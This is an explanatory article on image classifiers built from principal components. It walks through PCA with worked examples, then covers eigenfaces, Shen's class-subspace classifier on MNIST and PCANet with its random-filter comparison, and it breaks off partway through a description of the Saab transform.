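# Can Transparent Models Built from Principal Components Match Deep Image Classifiers?

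## What is a principal component, and how can it help recognise an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "7". The most accurate classifiers are deep networks, which pass the picture through several layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure sets the numbers that govern this arithmetic, often many millions of them, by working through labelled examples. A person who inspects these numbers one at a time can seldom say what any of them is for.

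The statisticians Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling laid out principal component analysis (PCA) in 1901 and 1933. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out in *Principal component analysis*, electronic computers later made it practical for all but small data sets. PCA computes the directions in which a set of images varies most. Some researchers have built classifiers from these directions, hoping that a person could follow how such a classifier works, and have measured how close its accuracy comes to that of a deep network.

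### Images as points

A greyscale digital image is a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. Placing the rows one after another turns the grid into a single list of numbers. An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a list of 784. A colour image of the same size gives a list three times as long, because each pixel has separate numbers for red, green and blue.

Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. Similarly, 784 numbers locate a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but the formulas for lengths, angles and straight lines are the same as in two or three dimensions.

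Images of any one kind of thing occupy very little of this space. An image made of 784 random brightnesses looks like static, and almost never like a digit. Handwritten 8s share a rough shape, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the points for the 8s form a cloud that is long in some directions, which PCA finds, and thin in most others.

### From covariance to components

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the images and μ their average, taken pixel by pixel. Standard PCA first subtracts μ from every image, a step with the name of centring. It then computes the covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each pixel:

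C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal entry for a pixel is its variance, the average squared difference between its brightness and its mean brightness. The entry for a pair of pixels is positive if the two tend to be bright together, and negative if one tends to be bright when the other is dark. (Many textbooks divide by n − 1. This rescales every entry alike and leaves the components as they are.)

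A direction in the space of images is a list p with one weight per pixel, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance of the images along that direction is pᵀCp, and the first principal component is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima give the short derivation: maximising pᵀCp while holding the length of p at 1 leads to the equation

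Cp = λp

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of C, which means the matrix scales it by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, without turning it. The variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue, so the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Jolliffe and Cadima reserve the term "principal component" for the coordinates of the data along these directions, but work on images usually uses it for the direction itself, which has one weight per pixel and can therefore be displayed as an image.

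The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the pixels, so dividing one eigenvalue by this total gives the share of variance its component explains. Analysts often keep enough components to reach a chosen share; Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common but subjective cut-off.

The remaining components span a subspace, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. To project an image x onto it, we subtract μ, compute the weighted sum pᵀ(x − μ) for each component p, multiply each component by its own weighted sum, and add the results. The projection is the point in the subspace closest to the centred image x − μ. The difference between the centred image and its projection is perpendicular to the subspace, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared length of the centred image equals the squared length of the projection plus that of the difference. No other subspace with the same number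 of dimensions gives a smaller total of these squared differences over the whole set of images.

### An example with two pixels

Take four images of two pixels each. Their average is (5, 5).

| Image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | (2, −2) |
| B | 3 | 7 | (−2, 2) |
| C | 6 | 6 | (1, 1) |
| D | 4 | 4 | (−1, −1) |

The squared differences for pixel 1 are 4, 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.5, and the average for pixel 2 is the same. The products of the two differences are −4, −4, 1 and 1, which average −1.5. The covariance matrix therefore has 2.5 in both diagonal entries and −1.5 in the other two. Its eigenvalues λ satisfy (2.5 − λ)² = 1.5², so they are 4 and 1.

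Putting λ = 4 back into Cp = λp gives the first component, (0.71, −0.71), which represents contrast, where one pixel brightens as the other darkens. Putting in λ = 1 gives the second, (0.71, 0.71), which represents overall brightness. Contrast explains 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the variance, and brightness explains the other 20%.

We can now project a new image, (8, 4), onto the first component alone. Its difference from the average is (3, −1), the weighted sum is 2.83, and the projection is (2, −2), which corresponds to the image (7, 3). The leftover, (1, 1), is the error from describing the image with one number instead of two. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the centred image, 10, is the sum of the squared lengths of the projection, 8, and the leftover, 2.

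### Leaving the mean in

Some classifiers skip the centring. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (Shen, 2021) scales images of handwritten digits to the same length, then computes components for each digit separately without subtracting any average. The calculation therefore uses the average of xxᵀ instead of the covariance matrix. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) shows that this uncentred matrix equals the covariance matrix plus μμᵀ, a term that acts only along the direction of the average image μ. If the average is large compared with the differences between images, this term dominates and pulls the first component towards the average.

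In the two-pixel example, the uncentred matrix has 27.5 on the diagonal and 23.5 elsewhere, with eigenvalues 51 and 4. The directions are the same as before, but brightness, the direction of the average, now comes first with 93% of the total, and contrast comes second with 7%. A share from uncentred PCA therefore includes the average image and is not comparable with a share of variance from centred PCA.

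The first component coincides with the average here only because the numbers are symmetrical. If we add 1 to the first pixel and subtract 1 from the second in all four images, the average becomes (6, 4) and the covariance matrix does not change. The first uncentred component then points along (1, 0.65) and the average along (1, 0.67), less than a degree apart. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) proves a general upper bound on this angle, which depends on the squared length of the average and on the gap between the largest and smallest variances. For these four images the bound is about 14 degrees, much larger than the actual angle. The paper also examines a rule of thumb that k + 1 uncentred components can roughly replace the average and k centred ones, and finds that it holds approximately when the average is large.

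Brightness in a picture is never negative, and Honeine notes that for such data, under mild conditions, all the weights in the first uncentred component are positive. This component therefore resembles an ordinary picture. Shen's first component for the digit 8, for example, looks like an average 8. The later components must be at right angles to the first, so they mix positive and negative weights and look stranger. Shen interprets the second as the tilt of the handwriting, the third as a sideways shift or a thickening of the stroke, and the fourth as a vertical shift.

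### Eigenfaces

Engineers were already using PCA to read text in the 1970s. Shen cites a 1978 system for reading postal addresses as an example of the usual design, in which PCA shortened the description of each image and a separate classifier then chose the label. Work on faces later introduced many more computer vision researchers to the method. In *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, Sirovich and Kirby (1987) photographed 115 young white men, most of them students at Brown University, at 128 by 128 pixels. Each picture was a list of 16,384 numbers. After PCA, about 40 numbers were enough to rebuild pictures cropped to the eyes and nose to within 3% error, though whole faces needed more. The components also worked for people outside the original set. With 40 components, the error was 2.4% and 3.9% for two women, and 7.8% for a person whom Sirovich and Kirby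 deliberately photographed in poor light.

Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, moved from rebuilding faces to recognising them. They called the components "eigenfaces" and the subspace these span "face space". Their program projected each new picture onto face space. It used the distance between the picture and face space to judge whether the picture showed a face, and compared the position of the projection with the stored positions of known people to identify whose face it was. They made the calculation feasible on the computers of the time with a shortcut. With 16 training pictures, it is enough to find the eigenvectors of a 16 by 16 matrix instead of the full covariance matrix, which would have 16,384 rows. Later classifiers compute a separate subspace for each class and compare how well each one fits the image.

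Turk and Pentland tested the method on more than 2,500 images of 16 people, using seven eigenfaces and one training picture per person. The program named the right person about 96% of the time when the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when the face appeared at a different size. Changes in size probably caused more errors than changes in lighting because the method compares pixels in fixed positions, and resizing a face moves its features onto different pixels, while new lighting leaves them in place.

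Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, recalls that the project began with a company that wanted a television set-top box to register who was watching. Turk and Pentland chose PCA partly to avoid the "black box" of neural networks, so that they could understand and debug their method. Turk also wrote that more accurate methods had long since overtaken eigenfaces and that it was time to stop using eigenfaces even as a baseline.

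### Neurons, layers and training

A deep network consists of neurons. *Green Learning* (Kuo and Madni, 2022), a survey of classifiers that don't use the usual training of deep networks, divides the work of a neuron into two steps. The neuron first multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products, usually together with a constant. It then passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The first step is the same operation as projecting an image onto a principal component, except that the weights have a different origin.

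Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, a neuron has weights for only a small patch, say 5 by 5 pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can detect an edge or a corner wherever it appears. The last layer has one neuron for each class, and the class with the highest output is the network's prediction.

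The network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program runs labelled images through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many thousands of times. PCA, by contrast, does not reduce a loss through repeated adjustments, and it uses labels only if a researcher first sorts the images by class.

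### Four datasets and one question

Most comparisons between PCA-based classifiers and deep networks use one of four public collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Training / test images | Numbers per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags, greyscale, 28 × 28 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 784 | 10 |
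| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Large colour photographs, commonly cropped to 224 × 224 | about 1.28 million / 50,000 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

MNIST is the easiest of the four. Its digits are centred on a plain background, so a given pixel means roughly the same thing from one image to the next. (Kuo and Madni list its images as 32 by 32 pixels, which includes a blank border added for an early network called LeNet-5.) Fashion-MNIST has the same format but harder content. In CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the objects vary in position, pose, size and background, the kind of variation that eigenfaces handled poorly. The ImageNet row describes the 1,000-class selection that researchers normally use, and its 50,000 "test" images are officially a validation set.

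A classifier's accuracy is the percentage of test images it labels correctly, and its error rate is the percentage it gets wrong. The test images are not used in training. When two classifiers are both highly accurate, a small difference in accuracy can be a large relative difference in errors. On MNIST, Shen's best PCA-based classifier reached 96.12% accuracy, and the deep network Shen used for comparison reached 98.15%. The gap is about two percentage points, but the network made less than half as many mistakes on the 10,000 test images (185, compared with 388).

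Shen concluded that classical and understandable parts can account for most of the network's accuracy. This involves one claim about whether a classifier whose parts a person can understand is as accurate as the network, on photographs as well as digits, and another about what equal accuracy would mean. It could mean that the deep network has learned something like principal components by another route, or only that the task is easy enough for two quite different methods to solve.

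## How close do class subspaces come on handwritten digits?

Shen's classifier gives each of the ten digits its own subspace and labels a new image with the digit whose subspace is nearest. The basic version misclassifies about one MNIST test image in fifteen. Adding rotated copies of the components and extra subspaces for unusual handwriting removes 40% of those errors. The improved version is still less accurate than a small neural network and several simple methods from the 1990s.

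### One subspace for each digit

The program scales every image to length 1 and runs uncentred PCA separately on the roughly 6,000 training images of each digit. For each digit, it keeps the fewest leading components whose eigenvalues add up to at least 80% of the total. This gives an average of about 13 components per digit, or 130 in all.

To classify an image x, the program computes the weighted sum of its pixels with every component, squares the results and adds them up digit by digit. If digit A has the components v₁, …, vₖ, its score is

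u_A(x) = (v₁ᵀx)² + … + (vₖᵀx)²

and the digit with the highest score becomes the label.

The weighted sums are the coordinates of the projection of x onto the subspace of digit A, so the score is the squared length of that projection. Since x has length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives

u_A(x) = 1 − d_A(x)²

where d_A(x) is the distance from x to the subspace. The digit with the highest score is therefore the digit with the closest subspace. The score is also the squared cosine of the angle between the image and the subspace, so a high score means a small angle.

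For example, the four-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1. Suppose there are two classes with two components each.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Components | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 |
| Weighted sums | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.85 |
| Score | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 | 0.16 + 0.72 = 0.88 |
| Projection | (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0) |
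| Leftover | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.2) |
| Squared distance | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Class B is the better match because its reconstruction is only slightly off on the first two pixels and correct on the third, while class A's reconstruction is exact on the first two but misses the third completely.

Doubling the brightness of a test image would multiply all its scores by four and leave the predicted class unchanged. Scaling images to length 1 therefore matters mainly in training, where it stops images with thick, bright strokes from influencing the components more than those with thin, faint strokes.

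The calculation has the form of a two-layer neural network. The first layer has one neuron per component, which computes the weighted sum and squares it. The second has ten neurons, one per digit, each of which adds up the squares with weight 1 for its own digit's components and 0 for all others. PCA supplies the first layer's weights, and the designer fixes the second layer's.

### An old rule, and how many components it needs

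Classifiers of this kind are much older than Shen's paper. *Two-dimensional subspace classifiers for face recognition* (Cevikalp, Yavuz and colleagues, 2009) credits the first, CLAFIC (class-featuring information compression), to Watanabe and colleagues in the 1960s. CLAFIC runs uncentred PCA on each class and picks the class with the longest projection. Shen's basic version uses the same rule, though Shen does not cite CLAFIC. Shen also keeps fewer components than CLAFIC, which typically keeps enough to cover at least 90% of the eigenvalue total, according to Cevikalp and colleagues.

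A later variant subtracts each class's mean from its training images before PCA, and from the test image before comparing it with that class. The centred test image then has a different length for each class, so the longest projection no longer identifies the closest subspace, and the program has to compare distances instead.

Researchers still use the rule, often on the outputs of deep networks instead of pixels. *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) uses a network to turn an image into learned features, then assigns the image to the nearest class subspace. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the angles between a layer's output and the class subspaces for that layer.

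Accuracy falls when the subspaces have too few components to fit images of their own class well, or so many that the subspaces of different classes overlap. If every digit kept all 784 components, every subspace would contain every image and all ten scores would equal 1.

*Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*, a hobbyist's set of experiments from 2015, scaled each test image to length 1 and compared it with the average image of each digit, also scaled to length 1. This gave the right label for 82.36% of the test images. The method is close to keeping one uncentred component per digit, because the first uncentred component points in almost the same direction as the average. Shen's basic version, with about 13 components per digit, reaches 93.49%, so the other dozen add about 11 percentage points.

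The same hobbyist also tried centred PCA on each digit and found that about 30 components gave nearly the best result, 94.62%. That program did not scale the images and measured the leftover by summing absolute pixel differences instead of squared ones, so the two results are not strictly comparable. In both, plain class subspaces classified 93% to 95% of MNIST correctly.

A single subspace for all the digits does much worse. *Principal Component Classification* (2022) adds ten numbers to each training image's list of pixel values, one per digit, to record its label, and runs a single PCA on the longer lists. For a test image, the program sets the ten added numbers to zero, projects the list onto the leading components and takes the label from the largest of the ten numbers in the projection. This method classified 80.9% of the test images correctly with 16 components and 85.4% with 618.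 It is a linear classifier, because each of the ten output numbers is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A class-subspace score contains squares of pixel values and products of pairs of them, so it can also reflect whether two pixels tend to be bright together.

A weakness of class subspaces is that each one is fitted without regard to the other classes. PCA on the 7s finds the ways 7s vary most, whether or not these help to tell a 7 from other digits. Cevikalp and colleagues write that the features most typical of a class are seldom the most useful for telling it apart, although the method can still work well when images have many pixels.

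### Rotated components and error groups

Shen's first addition deals with slant. People write the same digit at slightly different angles, and a tilted 7 may lie far from a subspace built mostly from upright 7s. Shen gives each digit three subspaces, one from the original components and one each from copies rotated 12 degrees to either side, and uses the highest of the three scores. Rotating a component gives the same weighted sum as rotating the test image by the same angle in the opposite direction, so Shen can rotate the components once, in advance, instead of rotating every test image several ways.

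Large rotations would be harmful because a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Mirror images are not useful either, because most digits are no longer valid digits when reflected. Shen also left out horizontal and vertical shifts because the makers of MNIST had already centred the digits.

The other addition uses the classifier's mistakes. The program runs the basic version on the 60,000 training images and groups them by true and predicted label. One group contains all the 7s misclassified as 4s. Many of these have a bar through the stem, which is common in continental Europe, and a small hook at the left end of the top stroke. The people who wrote the MNIST digits were [employees of the US Census Bureau and high-school students], so crossed 7s are probably a minority in the training set, and the leading components for 7 capture little of the bar.

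The program runs PCA on every group of at least 20 images, again keeping 80% of the eigenvalue total, and ignores smaller groups. The digit 7, for example, then has a main subspace built from the 7s that the basic version read correctly, plus others for 7s misread as 4s and for any other common confusion. The digit's score is the highest score from any of its subspaces. Shen does not try to identify the cause of each confusion, and assumes only that a sizeable group of errors probably has one.

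Both additions have forerunners. In the mid-1990s, *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Mixtures of Linear Models*, by Hinton, Revow and Dayan, gave each digit ten subspaces to cover different writing styles. Their program divided the images of a digit into ten groups, ran PCA on each group, moved each image to the group whose components reconstructed it best, and repeated the last two steps until no image moved. These groups cover all the images of a digit, whereas Shen's extra groups cover only those the basic version got wrong.

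Hinton and colleagues also allowed for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. For each image, they computed how these distortions would change the pixels and added the changes to the covariance matrix before PCA. The leading components then include directions for the distortions, so a slightly tilted digit stays close to the subspace for its class without rotated copies in the training set. They tested their program on digits from US mail, scaled to 16 by 16 pixels, so its error rates can't be compared with those on MNIST.

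The Averaged Learning Subspace method learns from mistakes in a different way. Cevikalp and colleagues describe it as a version of CLAFIC with repeated corrections. After each pass through the training images, the program gives extra weight in each class's matrix to the images of that class that it misclassified, subtracts a multiple of the matrix for the images it wrongly assigned to that class, and recomputes the components. This turns the correct class's subspace towards a misclassified image and the wrongly chosen class's subspace away from it. Each class still has only one subspace, so the same subspace has to represent both ordinary and crossed 7s.

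### What the additions achieve

The table gives Shen's results, with the number of errors worked out from the accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 93.50% | 93.49% | 651 |
| With rotations | 94.11% | 94.09% | 591 |
| With error groups | 96.23% | 94.93% | 507 |
| With both | 96.99% | 96.12% | 388 |
| Two-layer network trained by gradient descent | not given | 98.15% | 185 |

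The basic version does equally well on training and test images. It describes roughly 6,000 images of each digit with about 13 components, too few to capture much of what is peculiar to individual images. Error groups raise training accuracy by 2.73 points but test accuracy by only 1.44. Shen points out that the extra components come from the training images. Some of the groups may also be very small, and components from a few dozen images will fit those images better than new ones.

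Differences between writers may widen the gap. About 250 people wrote the training digits, and none of them wrote any of the test digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). A group of unusual 7s in the training set could come largely from a few people with the same habit, and would then help less in classifying other people's digits.

Rotations add 0.60 points to the basic version and 1.19 points to the version with error groups. This may be because a small group contains few examples of each slant, so its subspace gains more from rotated copies than a subspace built from thousands of images does.

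Shen chose the 12-degree angle by comparing the accuracy of different settings, but did not say whether the comparison used training or test images. If it used test images, the reported result is somewhat too favourable. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, describes this as a general problem with MNIST, which has no separate set of images for choosing settings. The effect here is probably small. Rotations improved the basic version by 0.61 points on the training images and 0.60 on the test images, so the gain does not depend on a chance fit to the test set. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 images is also only about 0.2 points at this accuracy, much less than the gain from either addition.

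### Older and simpler methods

The two-layer network in Shen's comparison is small, with 400 neurons in the first layer and ten in the second. Many other methods have been tested on MNIST since the 1990s, and LeCun and colleagues keep a list of their error rates. The next table converts some of these into accuracies, leaving out entries that rely on straightened or artificially distorted digits. It also includes Shen's results and the nearest-neighbour result on 30 components from *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks*.

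| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 88.0% |
| Class subspaces, basic version | 93.49% |
| Two-layer network from 1998, 300 neurons in the first layer | 95.3% |
| Nearest neighbours on pixels | 95.0% to 96.9% |
| Class subspaces with rotations and error groups | 96.12% |
| 40 principal components and a quadratic classifier | 96.7% |
| Nearest neighbours on 30 principal components | 97.38% |
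| Two-layer network in the 2021 comparison, 400 neurons in the first layer | 98.15% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 98.6% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network from 1998 | 99.05% |

A linear classifier computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the digit with the largest sum. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase. It finds the training images closest to the new one and takes the most common label among them. *Non-neural MNIST benchmarks* reduced every image to its coordinates along 30 components, computed from all the digits together, and then used the three nearest neighbours. This was slightly more accurate than using all 784 pixels and cut the running time from about 25 minutes to half a minute.

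A support vector machine finds the boundary between two classes with the widest margin on both sides. The boundary depends only on the training images nearest to it, called the support vectors. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two images. A Gaussian kernel, which falls off quickly with distance, lets the boundary curve around the classes. A support vector machine with this kernel made fewer errors than the neural network Shen used as the benchmark.

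Whether class subspaces recover most of a network's accuracy depends on which network they are compared with and how well it was trained. Shen's full classifier is more accurate than the two-layer network from 1998, which has the same general design as the one from 2021. Another two-layer network on the list, from 2003, has 800 neurons in its first layer and reached 98.4% with a different loss. The full classifier makes about four times as many errors as LeNet-5.

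The classifier in the table most similar to Shen's is the quadratic one. It runs PCA once, on all the digits together, and describes each image by its coordinates along 40 components. It then forms all 820 squares and pairwise products of these coordinates and learns from the labels how to weight them for each digit. The class-subspace score is also made of squares and products, but PCA sets their weights without comparing digits. The quadratic classifier made 330 errors, 58 fewer than Shen's full version.

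Shen knew of such classifiers but deliberately left them out. To keep the comparison with deep networks like for like, Shen limited the model to weighted sums, fixed functions of one number, and a choice of the largest result. Shen regarded polynomial classifiers, such as the quadratic one, as outside that framework.

A quadratic classifier can take the same form, which weakens this reason. For each digit, the learned weights form a symmetric 40 × 40 matrix, and the digit's score is a weighted sum of the squared coordinates along the matrix's 40 eigenvectors, plus a constant. Ten digits therefore need 400 neurons that square their weighted sums, followed by ten neurons that add up the results. This is the same architecture as the basic class-subspace network, with as many neurons as the network trained by gradient descent. However, each squaring neuron would no longer correspond to a principal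 component of one digit, and Shen also wanted neurons that resemble the images.

Much of the further progress on MNIST came from better handling of distortions. On LeCun and colleagues' list, straightening slanted digits before classification cut the error rate from 12.0% to 8.4% for a linear classifier, from 5.0% to 2.4% for nearest neighbours, and from 4.7% to 1.6% for the two-layer network with 300 neurons. Shen's rotations helped less, cutting the basic version's error rate from 6.5% to 5.9%.

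Keysers compared four of the best systems of the time, with error rates between 0.42% and 0.63%. One was a convolutional network, one was a support vector machine, and two were nearest-neighbour classifiers that bent one image to match another before comparing them. All four allowed for distortions, either by training on altered copies of the digits or by flexible matching, and Keysers concluded that the type of classifier mattered somewhat less. The systems often failed on different images, and all four misclassified only eight of the 10,000 test digits.

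By 2012, a committee of 35 convolutional networks had reduced the error rate to 0.23%, close to the 0.2% that Keysers cites as an estimate of the human error rate. Shen did not test the class-subspace network on any other dataset, and expected its accuracy elsewhere to depend on the kind of image.

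## Do layers of principal-component filters keep up on harder images, and do the components earn the accuracy?

A class subspace compares whole images pixel by pixel, so a digit that moves a few pixels to one side can end up far from its own subspace. Convolutional networks handle such shifts better because they apply the same small filters at every position. Several researchers have kept this layout but computed the filters with PCA instead of gradient descent. On MNIST, the resulting classifiers make nearly as few errors as the deep networks of their time. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the best-known ones label 71% to 79% of the test images correctly, while deep networks now exceed 95%. Random filters in the same layout do equally well on ordinary MNIST, which suggests that the principal components contribute less to the accuracy than they seem to.

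### PCANet step by step

Chan, Jia and colleagues (2014), in *PCANet*, wanted a very simple network to serve as a baseline for judging more elaborate ones. For MNIST, their program cuts out the 7 by 7 pixel patch around every pixel of every training image, about 47 million patches in all, and subtracts each patch's average brightness. Accuracy falls considerably without this subtraction. The program then runs one PCA on the patches from all ten digits, without using the labels. The eight leading components, each with 49 weights laid out as a 7 by 7 grid, become the first set of filters.

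As in a convolutional layer, the program applies each filter at every position, and the weighted sums form a new image, called a map. Eight filters turn one digit into eight maps. The program then cuts patches out of these maps, runs PCA on them in the same way and keeps eight more filters. Applying each new filter to each of the eight maps produces 64 maps.

The steps so far are all linear, so two filters in a row are equivalent to one larger filter, in this case 13 by 13 pixels. Using two steps mainly reduces the number of weights, from 10,816 for sixty-four separate 13 by 13 filters to 784 for two sets of eight 7 by 7 filters. Chan and colleagues' single-step version did slightly better on MNIST (0.62% error, compared with 0.66%) but worse on most of the harder variations they tested.

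Next, the program replaces each number in the 64 maps with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each first-stage map has eight second-stage maps, so it now has eight bits at each pixel, which the program reads as a whole number between 0 and 255. Suppose the eight outputs at one pixel are 0.3, −0.1, 0.7, −0.2, −0.5, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.9. The bits are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their place values are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so the pixel's code is 1 + 4 + 32 = 37.

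Finally, the program divides each coded map into blocks and counts how often each code occurs in each block. With L₁ filters in the first stage, L₂ in the second and B blocks, the list of counts has

2^L₂ × L₁ × B

entries. Eight filters in each stage give 2,048 entries per block. Sixteen 7 by 7 blocks would cover an MNIST digit exactly, for a total of 32,768 entries, and the list is longer still in practice because the blocks overlap by half. PCA usually shortens the description of an image, but this description is more than 40 times as long as the original list of 784 pixels. A linear support vector machine then learns from the labels how to weight the counts.

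The method tolerates small movements because a stroke can shift within its block without changing the counts much. In a test on faces, a two-stage PCANet stayed above 90% accuracy when the pictures were shifted by up to four pixels, rotated by up to 8 degrees or resized by a few per cent.

PCANet is only partly transparent. A person can look at all 16 filters and see that they respond to edges and stripes at different angles. But the classifier on top usually has one weight per count for each digit, or more than 300,000 weights in total. The codes being counted are also hard to interpret, since code 37 in a particular block, for example, records the signs of eight weighted sums.

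### The random-filter control

PCANet misclassified 66 of the 10,000 MNIST test images (0.66%), compared with 95 for LeNet-5 and 388 for Shen's best class-subspace network. The best deep networks listed by Chan and colleagues, excluding those trained on distorted copies of the digits, had error rates of 0.45% to 0.53%. Chan and colleagues considered differences at this level too small to mean much.

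RandNet, a version built to find out how much the principal components contribute, replaces them with random numbers drawn from a bell curve and keeps the rest of the design unchanged. Another version, LDANet, takes its filters from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions in which the differences between classes are large relative to the variation within each class. The table shows the error rates of the two-stage versions, in per cent. All the tasks except standard MNIST have 50,000 test images and at most 10,000 training images.

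| Task | Random filters | PCA filters | LDA filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MNIST | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| MNIST with fewer training images | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Rotated digits | 8.47 | 7.37 | 7.52 |
| Digits on random noise | 13.47 | 6.19 | 6.81 |
| Digits on photographs | 11.65 | 10.95 | 12.42 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 43.69 | 35.48 | 38.54 |
| Tall or wide rectangles | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
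| The same rectangles with photographs | 17.00 | 14.08 | 16.20 |
| Convex or concave shapes | 5.45 | 4.36 | 7.22 |

On standard MNIST, the two-stage design made three fewer errors with random filters than with principal components, a difference well within chance. PCA therefore adds nothing measurable there, and the accuracy must come from the rest of the design: small patches, the same filters applied everywhere, codes made of signs, counts within blocks, and a classifier trained on 60,000 labelled digits. PCA does help the one-stage version, reducing the error rate from 1.32% with random filters to 0.94%.

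Random filters probably work because the sign of a random weighted sum carries some information about a patch. If two patches, treated as lists of numbers, are separated by an angle of θ radians, a random filter gives both the same sign with probability 1 − θ/π. Similar patches therefore tend to get similar codes whatever the filters are, and with enough labelled examples the classifier can learn which codes go with which digit.

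Principal components do improve accuracy when there is noise behind the digits, cutting the error rate from 13.47% with random filters to 6.19%. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel varies equally in every direction, but strokes vary much more in some directions than in others. The leading components point along the directions in which strokes vary most, so their weighted sums contain more stroke and less noise than those of random filters.

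PCA helps only a little when the digits are placed on photographs, reducing the error from 11.65% to 10.95%. This may be because patches of a photograph vary most in much the same smooth directions as patches of a digit. That can't be the whole explanation, since PCA helps considerably more when the digits on photographs are also rotated.

The largest gains came from face recognition. Chan and colleagues tested the three versions on MultiPIE, a collection of photographs of 337 people. In the hardest test, where lighting, expression and pose all changed, the program identified 66.5% of the pictures with PCA filters, 46.7% with LDA filters and 42.5% with random filters. It had only one reference picture per person and chose the most similar one. There was no trained classifier to make up for poor filters, which may be why the choice of filters mattered much more than on MNIST.

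Using the labels to choose the filters helped little. LDANet was slightly better than PCANet on three of the nine tasks in the table and worse on the other six.

### PCANet on small photographs

For CIFAR-10, Chan and colleagues enlarged the network, using 40 filters in the first stage instead of eight. Each 5 by 5 patch had 75 numbers because each pixel has three colour values. To make an object's position matter less, they also took the largest count of each code within 21 regions of the image, ranging from the whole image to sixteenths of it. This produced 215,040 numbers per image, which they reduced to 26,880 with another PCA.

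PCANet reached 77.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 78.67% with 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters combined. Network in Network, the best deep network listed in the paper, reached 89.59%. PCANet had nearly matched deep networks on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it made more than twice as many errors as the best one.

Their list also includes k-means, which groups similar patches and uses the average of each group as a filter. With 4,000 such filters it reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than either version of PCANet, so principal components showed no special advantage over another simple way of learning from patches. But the two systems differ in other ways, including the number of filters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PCA. A RandNet result would come closer to doing so, but the CIFAR-10 results don't include one, so it's unclear how much of the 77% accuracy is due to the components.

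Chan and colleagues concluded that PCANet performs well when the images are roughly aligned and don't vary much in scale or pose. They expected it to be insufficient for ImageNet.

### The Saab transform

C.-C. Jay Kuo's group at the University of Southern California has developed another family of PCA-based classifiers. The group began with a question about the ReLU, the fixed function in most convolutional networks that turns negative numbers into zero. A filter that detects a dark vertical stripe between two white ones gives a positive number for that pattern and an equally large negative number for the reverse, a white stripe between two dark ones. A positive output multiplied by a positive weight in the next layer has the same effect as a negative output multiplied by a negative weight, so the next layer may fail to distinguish the two patterns. The ReLU prevents this by blocking the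 negative outputs.

The group's first alternative, the Saak transform, pairs every principal component with its negative and lets the ReLU block one of the two. This keeps the information but doubles the number of outputs. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*, replaced it with the Saab transform (subspace approximation with adjusted bias), which works as follows:

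1. The first filter has equal weights everywhere, so it measures the average brightness of the patch.
2. The program removes this average and runs PCA on what is left. The leading components become the other filters.
3. It adds the same constant to every output. The constant is at least as large as the length of the longest input, which guarantees that no output is negative.

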